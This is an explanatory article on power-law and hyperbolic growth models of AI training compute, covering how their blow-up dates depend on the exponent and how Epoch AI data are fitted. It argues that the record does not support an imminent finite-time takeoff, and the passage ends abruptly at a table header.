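# Power-Law Growth in AI Compute and Investment, and Whether It Implies a Takeoff Date

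## The growth equation and what its exponent decides

Power-law growth is growth whose speed depends on a power of the size already reached. In symbols,

dc/dt = k c^p

Here c is the quantity that grows, t is time, and dc/dt is the amount c gains per unit of time. The constant k scales this rate, and the exponent p determines how the rate changes as c gets larger. If p = 0, c gains the same amount every year whatever its size. If p = 1, doubling c doubles its yearly gain, and if p = 2, doubling c quadruples it. Demographers, economists and epidemiologists have used the equation. In work on artificial intelligence, c may stand for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), company spending on chips and data centres, or a score of what AI systems can do.

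The equation interests forecasters because, when p exceeds one, its solution reaches infinity at a finite date. This is the blow-up date, written t*, which mathematicians also call a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects infinite compute or money, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field does. Some writers nevertheless read t* as an estimate of when an AI takeoff will come.

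Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI contributes to its own improvement. The more careful definitions don't require anything to become infinite. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measured the speed of takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), takeoff runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Either period could begin and end long before a blow-up date, or occur even if the equation has no such date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates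 rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, and in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They observe that writers who publish a singularity date differ over which of the two they mean. With p above one, the equation gives only Type II dates, so treating such a date as a takeoff date requires a further argument that connects the two.

### Solving the equation

It helps to work with the growth rate g, the gain as a proportion of the present size: g = (dc/dt)/c. Dividing the equation by c gives

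g = k c^(p−1)

A quantity that multiplies by 4.5 every year has a growth rate g = ln 4.5, about 1.504 per year, where ln is the natural logarithm. As c rises, the growth rate stays at k if p = 1, rises if p is above one, and falls if p is below one.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves c on one side, which gives c^(−p) dc = k dt, and add up both sides from the starting size c₀ at time zero. For any p other than one the result is

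[c^(1−p) − c₀^(1−p)] / (1−p) = k t

Solving for c, and writing g₀ for the starting growth rate k c₀^(p−1), gives

c(t) = c₀ [1 + (1−p) g₀ t]^(1/(1−p))

The constant k no longer appears, which is convenient because its units change with p, while anyone can read g₀ off a chart.

**When the exponent is below one**, the bracket grows linearly with time, so c eventually grows like t^(1/(1−p)). This is polynomial growth, which is linear for p = 0, quadratic for p = 0.5 and a tenth power for p = 0.9. Ord's table of such cases goes up to p = 0.999, where c grows like t^1000 but still does not become infinite in finite time. Growth continues without end while the growth rate falls towards zero, so it is subexponential. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, studied this case, using a "damping coefficient" equal to 1−p, because they thought economists were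 too quick to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. For output per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War, they found coefficients from 0.17 (United Kingdom) to 1.43 (Germany), which correspond to exponents of 0.83 and −0.43. The fit was remarkably good, though they did not claim that their account was better than the usual one, in which these economies were settling down to steady exponential growth.

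**When the exponent equals one**, the formula would divide by zero, so this case needs a separate integration. The result is ln c = ln c₀ + kt, or c = c₀ e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

**Exponent above one.** Now 1−p is negative and the bracket shrinks as time passes:

c(t) = c₀ [1 − (p−1) g₀ t]^(−1/(p−1))

When the bracket reaches zero, c is infinite. That happens after a time

time left = 1 / ((p−1) g)

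where g is the growth rate on the day the clock starts. This is hyperbolic growth. As Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out, the growth rate need only rise with an arbitrarily small positive power of c for the blow-up to occur. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes B for p−1 and s for k, and his blow-up time, y₀^(−B)/(sB), is the same expression, since s y₀^B is the starting growth rate. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applied the case p = 2, in which the time left is simply one divided by the growth rate. He took processor performance that doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of about 0.46 a year, and got 2.16 years from the moment AI takes over its own design. He also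 showed that the wait tends to infinity as the exponent falls towards one.

### Shrinking doublings and the time left

The time left before the finite date is the sum of all the remaining doubling times. Because g is proportional to c^(p−1), each doubling of c takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, and when p is above one, the time left shrinks by the same factor with each doubling. With p = 1.5 that factor is 0.71. If growth starts at a rate of 1.504 a year, the first doubling takes 0.39 years, the second 0.28 and the third 0.19, and the infinite series adds up to 1.33 years. With p = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and with p below one each takes longer than the last, so in both cases the sum is infinite and there is no finite date.

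The table applies the formula to a quantity that multiplies by 4.5 a year (own calculation, with g = ln 4.5 = 1.504). The third column gives the factor by which c must grow to double its growth rate (2^(1/(p−1))). The last column gives the factor by which c has grown when 90% of the time to the blow-up date has passed (10^(1/(p−1))).

| Exponent p | Time left, 1/((p−1)g) | Growth in c before g doubles | Growth in c with 90% of the time gone |
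|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 years | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 1.1 | 6.6 years | about 1,000-fold | 10^10-fold |
| 1.05 | 13 years | about a million-fold | 10^20-fold |
| 1.01 | 66 years | about 10^30-fold | 10^100-fold |

Exponents of 1.5 and 1.01 both imply a blow-up, but with 1.5 the acceleration is obvious within months. With an exponent of 1.01, c would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30 before its growth rate doubled, so the curve is practically an exponential over any range that physics might permit. Its blow-up date, 66 years away, depends almost entirely on what the equation implies for values that c will never reach.

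### How an error in the exponent becomes an error in the date

The time left is steep in p. Its derivative with respect to p is −1/((p−1)² g), so a standard error in the exponent, SE(p), the typical miss that chance in the data produces, turns into an error in the date of about

SE(p) / ((p−1)² g)

If the standard error of p is 0.05 and g is 1.504 as before (own calculation), the error in the date at p = 1.5 is 0.05/(0.25 × 1.504), or 0.13 years, about seven weeks. At p = 1.1 it is 0.05/(0.01 × 1.504), or 3.3 years. At p = 1.05 it is 13 years, as long as the wait itself. As a proportion of the wait, the error is SE(p)/(p−1), so it depends only on how many standard errors the estimate of p is above one.

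When p is near one, even this formula understates the uncertainty, because the true error is lopsided. If p is 1.1 with the same standard error, the estimated date is 6.6 years away. Raising p by one standard error brings the date forward to 4.4 years, and lowering it by the same amount pushes the date back to 13. Raising p by two standard errors gives 3.3 years, and lowering it by two standard errors gives p = 1, which means never. A single "plus or minus" figure can't express a range from 3.3 years to never. An average doesn't work either, because if the exponent has any real chance of lying just above one, the average wait over all possible exponents is infinite, however likely an early date is. A median is still usable if cases with no date count as later than all the others.

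The wait is much less sensitive to errors in the growth rate. If c multiplies by 4 a year instead of 4.5, the wait at p = 1.1 lengthens from 6.6 years to 7.2. Other kinds of forecasting models are also sensitive to assumptions about acceleration. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single parameter for superexponential growth in the AI Futures Model could shift the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

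### Reading the exponent off data

Taking logarithms of g = k c^(p−1) gives a straight line:

ln g = ln k + (p−1) ln c

One way to estimate p is to divide the record into intervals, calculate the growth rate g in each, plot ln g against ln c, and add one to the slope. In a classroom exercise for the Mathematical Association of America, Smith and Moore have students do much the same with world population, asking what power of the population its growth rate has been proportional to. The size plotted for each interval should be the geometric mean of its starting and ending sizes. Plotting the starting size instead tends to give too low an exponent, because an overestimate of the starting size both raises the plotted size and lowers the measured growth.

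With only two stretches the slope becomes a simple ratio, which gives the local exponent:

local exponent = 1 + (change in ln g) / (change in ln c)

A modest revision to one growth figure can change this ratio enough to halve the time left or rule out a blow-up, as some invented figures show. Suppose c grows 4-fold a year in an early period and 4.5-fold a year in a later one, when c is 100 times as large. The change in ln g is ln(1.504/1.386), or 0.082, and the change in ln c is ln 100, or 4.6. The local exponent is then 1.018 and the time left is 38 years. If the later growth were 5-fold a year, the exponent would be 1.032 and the time left 19 years. If it were 3.8-fold, the exponent would be 0.992 and there would be no blow-up.

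One can also fit the solution itself, estimating the exponent and the date together. Johansen and Sornette found such fits "highly degenerate" on long historical series, meaning that many combinations of values fit almost equally well, with typical errors differing by a few per cent at most. They then fixed a date in advance and plotted ln c against ln(t* − t), where hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with slope −1/(p−1). This method gives a unique exponent for each assumed date, but it hardly narrows the choice of date. Their plots for world population captured the acceleration with the date set at 2030, 2040 or 2050.

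The reason lies in how the exponent enters the curve. For small t the solution is approximately

ln c = ln c₀ + g₀ t + (p−1)(g₀ t)²/2

The first two terms give exponential growth. The exponent appears only in the third term, which bends the curve slightly. The next table shows three quantities that start at size 1 with the same growth rate of 1.504 a year (own calculation from the full solution).

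| Years elapsed | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 4.06 | 4.50 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 273 | 1,845 | 1.1 million |

The three curves differ by a few per cent after half a year and enormously after five years. With only two years of data, they are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because the starting growth rate is unknown and anyone fitting an exponential can choose the slope that fits best. On a logarithmic chart of the first two years, the best straight line stays within about 8% of the p = 1.1 curve and about 4% of the p = 0.9 curve, while the quantities grow 36-fold and 14-fold. If single data points scatter by a factor of two, a great many are needed to detect a bend that small. A longer record helps quickly, because the bend grows with the square of the time covered.

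Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, tested this in simulated epidemics. They used the same equation, with c as the cumulative number of cases, and set p between 0.90 and 0.96, just short of exponential. They generated 500 random outbreaks, fitted an exponential to the first three generations of infection (15 days), and forecast the next three. The forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within a few generations. With p = 0.96, one initial case and k = 0.4 per day (own calculation), the equation gives (1 + 0.04 × 0.4 × 15)^25, or about 217 cases, on day 15, and about 18,000 on day 30. An exponential with the same values on days 0 and 15 reaches 217², or about 47,000, on day 30. In this example, an error of 0.04 in the exponent makes the forecast 2.6 times the true value when the forecast covers as many days as the data. Chowell and Viboud also found that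 the exponential fitted visibly worse when they extended the record from three generations to five, so a longer record can help reveal the error.

Ord goes further, arguing that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a blow-up unless one assumes the form of the equation, because a blow-up depends on the quantity's behaviour all the way to infinity. He considers a local exponent above one to be some evidence of a blow-up, but limited evidence. His examples of growth that the power law does not cover include equations that accelerate forever without a singularity and feedback loops whose rounds cannot become arbitrarily short.

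### The same growth on another scale

An exponent belongs to a quantity on a particular scale. Suppose that one analyst tracks c and another tracks y = c^a, for some positive a. Then

dy/dt = a c^(a−1) × k c^p = a k y^(1 + (p−1)/a)

The second analyst finds the same kind of equation, with (p−1)/a in place of p−1. If the side of a square grows with p = 1.2, for example, its area, for which a = 2, grows with p = 1.1. The area's growth rate is also twice the side's, so the time left, 1/((p−1)g), is the same for both. Raising the quantity to a power therefore changes the exponent but not the date, and it cannot move the exponent from above 1 to below 1, or the reverse. An exponent of 1.1 for compute and one of 1.2 for spending might describe the same acceleration.

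If c grows exponentially, ln c grows linearly, so taking the logarithm changes the growth exponent from one to zero. Ord gives the example of computer chess, where progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress is exponential in those odds. Taking the logarithm does not change a blow-up date, because ln c becomes infinite at the same time as c. A score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, has no blow-up date because it cannot become infinite.

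### Which exponent economics would predict

It is hard to estimate p from short records, so many writers take it from theory. In economics, that theory concerns reinvestment. Let K be the stock of capital, meaning machines and buildings, and suppose an economy puts a fixed share s of its output into new capital. Ignoring wear and tear, dK/dt equals s times output. If output is proportional to K, then so is dK/dt, and p is one. Economists call this the AK model. If each added machine contributes less than the one before, so that output rises as K^α with α below one, then p equals α and growth is subexponential. For p to be above one, doubling everything that reinvestment builds up must more than double output.

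Technology can supply those increasing returns, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) gives an example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of one. Reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Output grows by a factor of four and then nine, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Aghion and colleagues also find accelerating growth when machines take over all research. In their simplest version, the stock of ideas A follows dA/dt = A^(1+φ), so p is 1+φ, and any φ above zero makes A infinite after a time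 1/(φ A₀^φ). If only goods production is automated and technology improves at its own steady pace, they get a Type I explosion instead, in which growth rates keep rising but there is no finite date at which output becomes infinite.

Roodman draws on 1960 work on population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot to explain what separates p = 1 from other exponents. If two groups each grow at the same fixed rate, their combined population also grows at that rate, so exponential growth does not require the members of a population to interact. For the growth rate to depend on the total population, they must interact, for example by competing for land, which slows growth, or by copying one another's inventions, which speeds it up.

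Economists disagree about how to treat exponents above one. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, called exactly constant returns to capital "a very nonrobust assumption", since even the slightest departure from it produces a different kind of growth. Groth and colleagues agree, and they choose exponents below one because increasing returns have the "nonsensical" implication of infinite output in finite time. Roodman argues instead that standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller fixes the growth of technology or population from outside, and that growth accelerates once every input can respond to output. Neither argument settles the value of p. The absurd infinity is a good reason not to trust the equation all the way to t*, but p could still have exceeded one over the range that people have observed. And if p = 1 requires a special coincidence, the true value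 could still be above or below one.

### Ceilings that early data do not show

Real quantities run into limits. Epidemiologists add one by multiplying the equation by a factor that falls to zero at a ceiling K, here the final number of cases:

dC/dt = r C^p (1 − C/K)

*Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* uses this form. While C is far below the ceiling K, the factor is almost exactly one and the equation reduces to the plain power law, as *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves* shows for a related model of COVID-19 deaths. That second study excludes exponents above one, partly because they would lead to a singularity. This objection applies only to the equation without a ceiling, since with a ceiling C levels off at K whatever the exponent.

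When C is one hundredth of K, the extra factor slows growth by 1%, too little to detect in realistic data. At 4.5-fold growth a year, C then takes only ln 10/1.504, or about a year and a half, to reach a tenth of the ceiling (own calculation, ignoring the slight slowdown). The local exponent gives a somewhat earlier warning. Differentiating ln g with respect to ln C in the equation above shows that this exponent is p − C/(K − C). For p = 1.1, it is still 1.09 at a hundredth of the ceiling, drops to 1.05 at a twentieth, and falls below one at an eleventh, where the growth rate peaks. The growth rate may therefore still be at its highest when only an elevenfold increase remains. Fitting the ceiling along with the other parameters seldom makes the forecast reliable. According to the study of Chile, the estimated final size is sensitive to small variations in p, and the model can put the peak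 too early.

A hyperbolic fit can still be useful below a ceiling. Ord compares it to an exponential, which describes the early part of an S-shaped curve very well. A hyperbola might similarly hold over many orders of magnitude and still fail before the date of its singularity. Johansen and Sornette read the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when a material changes phase. On that reading, t* is the latest date for that change. If c follows the equation with p above one, the equation has to fail before t*, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether it fails through a slowdown or a takeoff.

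### Comparing fits

An analyst who has fitted both an exponential and a hyperbola needs a way to choose, and simply asking which lies closer to the data will not do. The hyperbola contains the exponential as the special case p = 1, so it can always fit at least as well. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for that freedom:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The model with the lower score is preferred. With 50 points, one extra parameter adds ln 50, or 3.9, to the score, and in an ordinary least-squares fit the hyperbola must reduce the sum of squared errors by about 7.5% to offset it. A gap of 10 between two scores corresponds to odds of roughly 150 to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring model, if both were equally credible beforehand.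 The formula assumes that the points are independent, which they often are not when errors persist from one year to the next. It also tends to favour the exponential on a short record, because the bend is too small to offset the penalty for the extra parameter. That result is not evidence that p = 1, because the data cannot distinguish p = 1 from p = 1.1.

Cross-validation instead tests prediction. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each model to the rest, and compares how closely the models predict the hidden part. For growth over time, the analyst hides the latest data because the task is forecasting. Chowell and Viboud did this when they fitted models to three generations of an epidemic and checked them against the next three. Roodman fitted his model to world output up to 1700 and compared its predictions for 1820 with the historical estimate, which fell at the 95th percentile of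 the model's predicted distribution. The weakness of a test over the next few years is that it covers only that period, when the curves still lie close together.

The bootstrap measures how uncertain an estimate is. It creates many artificial data sets, either by drawing at random from the real points, with repeats allowed, or by simulating data from the fitted model. It then repeats the whole fit on each set, and the spread of the resulting exponents serves as the standard error of p. The 500 simulated outbreaks served a similar purpose, but their true exponent was chosen in advance. For blow-up dates, the bootstrap has an advantage over the error formula because the refits yield dates directly, which preserves the lopsided spread of the dates. Refits with an exponent of one or less yield no date but must still be counted. If 300 of 1,000 refits yield no date, the median over all 1,000 is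 the 500th earliest date, well into the later half of the 700 dates.

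## Training compute since 2010

The largest training run of 2010 took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP and the largest of 2025 about 5 × 10^26, a ten-billionfold increase. In 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development, compared hyperbolic and exponential fits to the first fourteen years of this record. It found no robust reason to prefer the hyperbolic fit and recommended summarising recent growth as 4- to 5-fold a year.

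The test covered 333 "notable" models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if the paper presenting it has more than 1,000 citations, if it set a record on a well-recognised benchmark, if it is historically important, or if many people use it. Frontier models are the notable models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Notable models as a whole vary widely in training compute. In Epoch AI's current list, one image classifier from July 2017 took 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, and another from that September took 2.3 × 10^15.

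Many of these figures are estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It labels a record "confident" if the figure should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 30, according to its notes on the data. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, but errors concentrated in recent models can make the growth rate appear to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change. Several of the largest recent models have only speculative figures.

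### Four curves and their scores

Epoch AI compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose slope changes at some date, one that may also jump at that date, and a hyperbola. It gave the hyperbola's equation only in separately published code and reported neither a fitted exponent nor a blow-up date. A general hyperbola, ln c = A − ln(t* − t)/(p−1), has three adjustable parameters (A, p and t*), one more than the exponential. The published scores are consistent with that difference (own calculation). For notable models, the hyperbola scored 2.68 BIC points worse than the exponential. That includes a penalty of ln 333, or 5.81 points, for the extra parameter, so without the penalty the hyperbola fitted better by 3.13 points. If growth were exponential, chance would produce an improvement at least that large 7.7% of the time, the same figure that Epoch AI's own significance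 test gives.

The next table shows the result for each group of models. The last column comes from 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

| Models | Exponential growth per year | Hyperbola's BIC minus exponential's | Resamples in which the hyperbola scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, from 2010 | 4.1-fold | +2.7 | 24% |
| Frontier, from 2010 | 5.3-fold | +36.7 | 0% |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | 5.3-fold | +39.1 | 0% |
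| Notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5-fold | +10.5 | 0% |
| Ten largest language models at each date | 10-fold | +18.7 | 0% |
| Google DeepMind's largest models, from 2012 | 4.9-fold | +7.8 | 0% |

For notable models, the exponential and the hyperbola fit almost equally well. A gap of 2.7 points corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 for the exponential. Cross-validation, which hid a tenth of the models at a time, very slightly favored the hyperbola, with a mean squared error of 3.24 against 3.27. If the logarithms are base ten, as the spread of the models suggests, the typical miss for either curve is a factor of about 60. A gentle bend is hard to detect in data this scattered, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

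The 24% is also not a probability that growth is hyperbolic. The curves with a break scored 6.2 and 9.5 points worse than the exponential on the real data, yet they scored better in 42% and 46% of the resamples. Each resample repeats some models by chance, and a curve that can put its break anywhere can fit those models closely. In one of these fits, the 90% range for recent growth ran from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year.

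The hyperbola's deficit of 36.7 points in the frontier result is oddly large. A hyperbola with p just above one is almost an exponential, so it should lose by at most the penalty for its extra parameter, which is 5.8 points even with all 333 models. The larger deficit means that the fitting procedure either could not bring the hyperbola close to p = 1 or failed to (own inference from the published scores). The same applies to the other large gaps in the table. They show how badly a visibly bent hyperbola fits these models, but they are much weaker evidence against an exponent of, say, 1.01. The evidence against any exponent above one is that the frontier growth rate fell over time, whereas such an exponent would make it rise.

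### The slowdown after 2018

After excluding two game-playing systems, Epoch AI found that an exponential curve with a slowdown fit the training compute of frontier models better than a simple exponential. The difference was 20.9 BIC points, and the curve with the slowdown fit better in every resample. After the slowdown, compute grew 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% range from 3.6 to 4.9. The best estimate for the date of the slowdown was January 2018, but estimates from the resamples ranged from October 2016 to August 2019.

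Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation. Early in the 2010s, researchers were running small experiments relative to the computing power they could have bought. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly with small clusters of chips. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. If this is right, part of the early growth came from researchers starting to use computing power they could already have bought, which an industry can do only once.

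The two excluded systems are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go players of 2017. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers growth after the break to 3.3-fold, because two very large runs just before 2018 make the line steeper before the break and flatter after it. Epoch AI's current list puts them at only 3.4 × 10^20 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a tenth or less of what Google's translation system GNMT used in 2016. On those figures they are no longer outliers, so whether to include them should matter much less.

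If the fit allows a jump as well as a change of slope, growth is 4.8-fold a year after August 2018 without the AlphaGo systems and 4.4-fold a year after June 2018 with them. Estimates of recent growth thus range from 3.3-fold to 4.8-fold a year, depending on two decisions that reasonable analysts could make either way. All four estimates are below the 5.3-fold average. That average changes little with the number of models counted as the frontier, staying between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold for anything from the top five to the top twenty. More drastic redefinitions have a larger effect. *Historical Baseline*, a set of working notes on the same kind of data, gives growth since 2018 of anywhere from 2.0-fold to 6.4-fold a year. The lowest figure comes from counting only models above 10^23 FLOP, which excludes the small early models and much of the growth with them.

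Data on language models show how a change in the sample can look like a change in growth. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, when the transformer architecture appeared, to May 2024. For the ten largest language models at each date, growth slowed around June 2020 to 5.0-fold a year, with a range from 3.1 to 7.3. Language models had started well below the largest systems in other fields and grew quickly until they caught up, around the time of GPT-3. Compute for OpenAI's main GPT models grew 10.9-fold a year, but that estimate is based on five models and ranges from 4.0 to 62.6, and a curve with slowing growth fits the data better.

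A similar effect may explain the possible acceleration among notable models. Up to June 2020, their training compute grew 3.2-fold a year, while that of frontier models grew 6.9-fold. Both estimates have since moved towards 4- to 5-fold. Because the notable group includes the frontier models, its average can grow faster even as frontier growth slows if small models drop out of the list. There is some sign that they do. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met the notability criteria, and coverage is likely to be thinner for smaller models. If so, faster growth in the average would reflect which models become notable more than how quickly developers scale up.

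### What changes if the record starts before 2010

The best argument for hyperbolic growth in compute is that growth was much slower before 2010, which Epoch AI notes suggests "the possibility of smoothly accelerating growth over time". *Historical Baseline* estimates growth of about 2.1-fold a year over the full history. That average includes the fast years since 2010, so the earlier rate was lower.

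Suppose, for illustration, that compute (c) grew 1.5-fold a year from 1950 to 2010 and 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (own calculation). The continuous annual growth rate (g) rose from 0.405 to 1.411, so ln g rose by 1.25. Between the midpoints of the two periods, 1980 and early 2017, ln c rose by 30 × 0.405 + 7.2 × 1.411, or 22.3. The local exponent is therefore 1 + 1.25/22.3, or 1.056. At that exponent, the blow-up date would be about 12.7 years after early 2017 (1/(0.056 × 1.411)), or around 2030.

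That date is near even though the exponent looks modest, and it depends on treating one step as part of a smooth curve. A step in 2010 followed by steady or slowing growth fits the record much better. The smooth curve implies that growth kept rising after 2017, to several hundredfold a year by late 2026, which did not happen. The step still matters because it shows that the growth rate of compute can more than triple within a few years for reasons absent from the earlier trend.

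### The newest estimates

Epoch AI has updated its growth estimates since its 2024 model comparison. Its regression on 428 notable models up to September 2025 gives growth of 4.7-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2, although the chart's headline figure is 4.4-fold. The earlier estimate was 4.1-fold. Growth may have sped up, but Epoch AI also added models to the database and revised old estimates, so the higher estimate alone doesn't establish that. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, 2026, gives 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% range of 4- to 6-fold a year.

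Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By October 2026, OpenAI had trained a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts its training compute at almost 10^27 operations, more than fifty million times the total for GPT-1 in 2018.

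Figures for Anthropic's models are rougher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Claude Mythos used around 10^27 FLOP, based on how much computing power Anthropic had. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027. If Anthropic's statement is right, several of the leading models of 2026 used less compute than Grok 3 did a year earlier.

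The record-setting runs give a rough check on recent growth (own calculation). Compute for the largest run grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, March 2023). From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew 2.9-fold a year if Astra came out in October 2026, or 4.0-fold if it came out in January 2026. The local exponent is then between 0.92 and 0.98. An undisclosed larger run would raise the exponent.

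The exponent is estimated from only three data points, so an error in one of them can change it substantially. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was 3.9-fold a year, and the exponent is 0.97. Even a record that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. If Grok 4 took three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the exponent rises to 1.05 and the fit gives a blow-up date in 2035, while if it took a third as much, the exponent falls to 0.83.

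### Which exponents the record allows

An exponent of 1.1 is easy to rule out over a range this wide, even though it is close to the exponential case of 1. At 4.1-fold a year for 14 years (own calculation), compute grows by 4.1^14, or about 3.8 × 10^8. With p = 1.1, the logarithmic growth rate is proportional to c^0.1, so it must rise by a factor of (3.8 × 10^8)^0.1, or 7.2. To average 4.1-fold, compute would have had to grow 1.9-fold a year at the start and 84-fold a year at the end. The blow-up date would be 2.3 years later, in 2026.

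For notable models, two stretches that do not overlap give a local exponent. Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020 and 4.4-fold from February 2022 to May 2024. The midpoints are eight years apart, and at the average pace of 4.1-fold, compute grew by a factor of about 80,000 between them, so ln c rose by 11.3. The growth rate rose from 1.163 to 1.482, which gives

local exponent = 1 + ln(1.482/1.163)/11.3 = 1.02

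The growth rate rose by about a quarter over that span, whereas with p = 1.1 it would have more than tripled. The later period is so short, however, that the 90% range for its growth rate runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The table below shows what each end of that range implies. It also includes the frontier models, for which the same method uses growth of 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020 and 4.2-fold a year after 2018. These two periods overlap slightly, which makes the slowdown look smaller than it was.

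| Growth in the two stretches (own calculation) | Local exponent | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Notable: 3.2-fold, then 4.4-fold | 1.02 | about 2055 |
| Notable: 3.2-fold, then 11.8-fold (top of range) | 1.07 | 2029 |
| Notable: 3.2-fold, then 1.5-fold (bottom of range) | 0.91 | none |
| Frontier: 6.9-fold, then 4.2-fold | 0.97 | none |
| Frontier: 5.9-fold, then 4.9-fold (most favourable ends) | 0.99 | none |

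As of May 2024, the data for notable models were consistent with exponents from about 0.91 to 1.07, and the earliest blow-up date was 2029. If the early growth was also at the bottom of its range, 2.7-fold, the exponent rises to 1.08 and the date becomes 2028, but both errors would have to occur together. The data for frontier models gave no blow-up date, even with each growth figure at the end of its range that most favours acceleration.

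Later training runs have ruled out the early dates. On the curve that blows up in 2029, compute would have grown about 1,100-fold between spring 2023 and July 2025, but the compute used in the largest known run grew 24-fold, from GPT-4 to Grok 4. A more generous limit for today combines the slow early growth of notable models, 3.2-fold, with the top of the current range for frontier language models, 6-fold. Mixing the two groups this way is most likely to produce an acceleration, yet it gives an exponent of only about 1.04 and a date in the late 2030s.

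Another way to test the curves is to project forward from a single model. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth of 4-fold a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini, and growth of 5-fold gave 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates the real figures at 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The next table extends the exercise to hyperbolas and newer models (own calculation). Each curve begins at GPT-3 with a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year.

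| Model | Estimated FLOP | p = 1 | p = 1.03 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^29 |
| GPT-6 Astra (by October 2026) | almost 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^37 |

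Even the exponential ends up too high. The p = 1.1 hyperbola is more than a thousand times too high for Grok 4 and absurdly high by October 2026. If growth was only 2.4-fold a year in 2020, a p = 1.1 curve does match the last point, 10^27 FLOP in October 2026, and its blow-up date moves to the end of 2031. But that curve puts GPT-4 at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of its estimated training compute.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

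Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the share of each chip's capacity that the run uses. For exponential growth to turn hyperbolic, the growth rate of at least one of these factors has to increase. Epoch AI measured how fast each factor grew across 63 frontier models released since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth (own calculation) |
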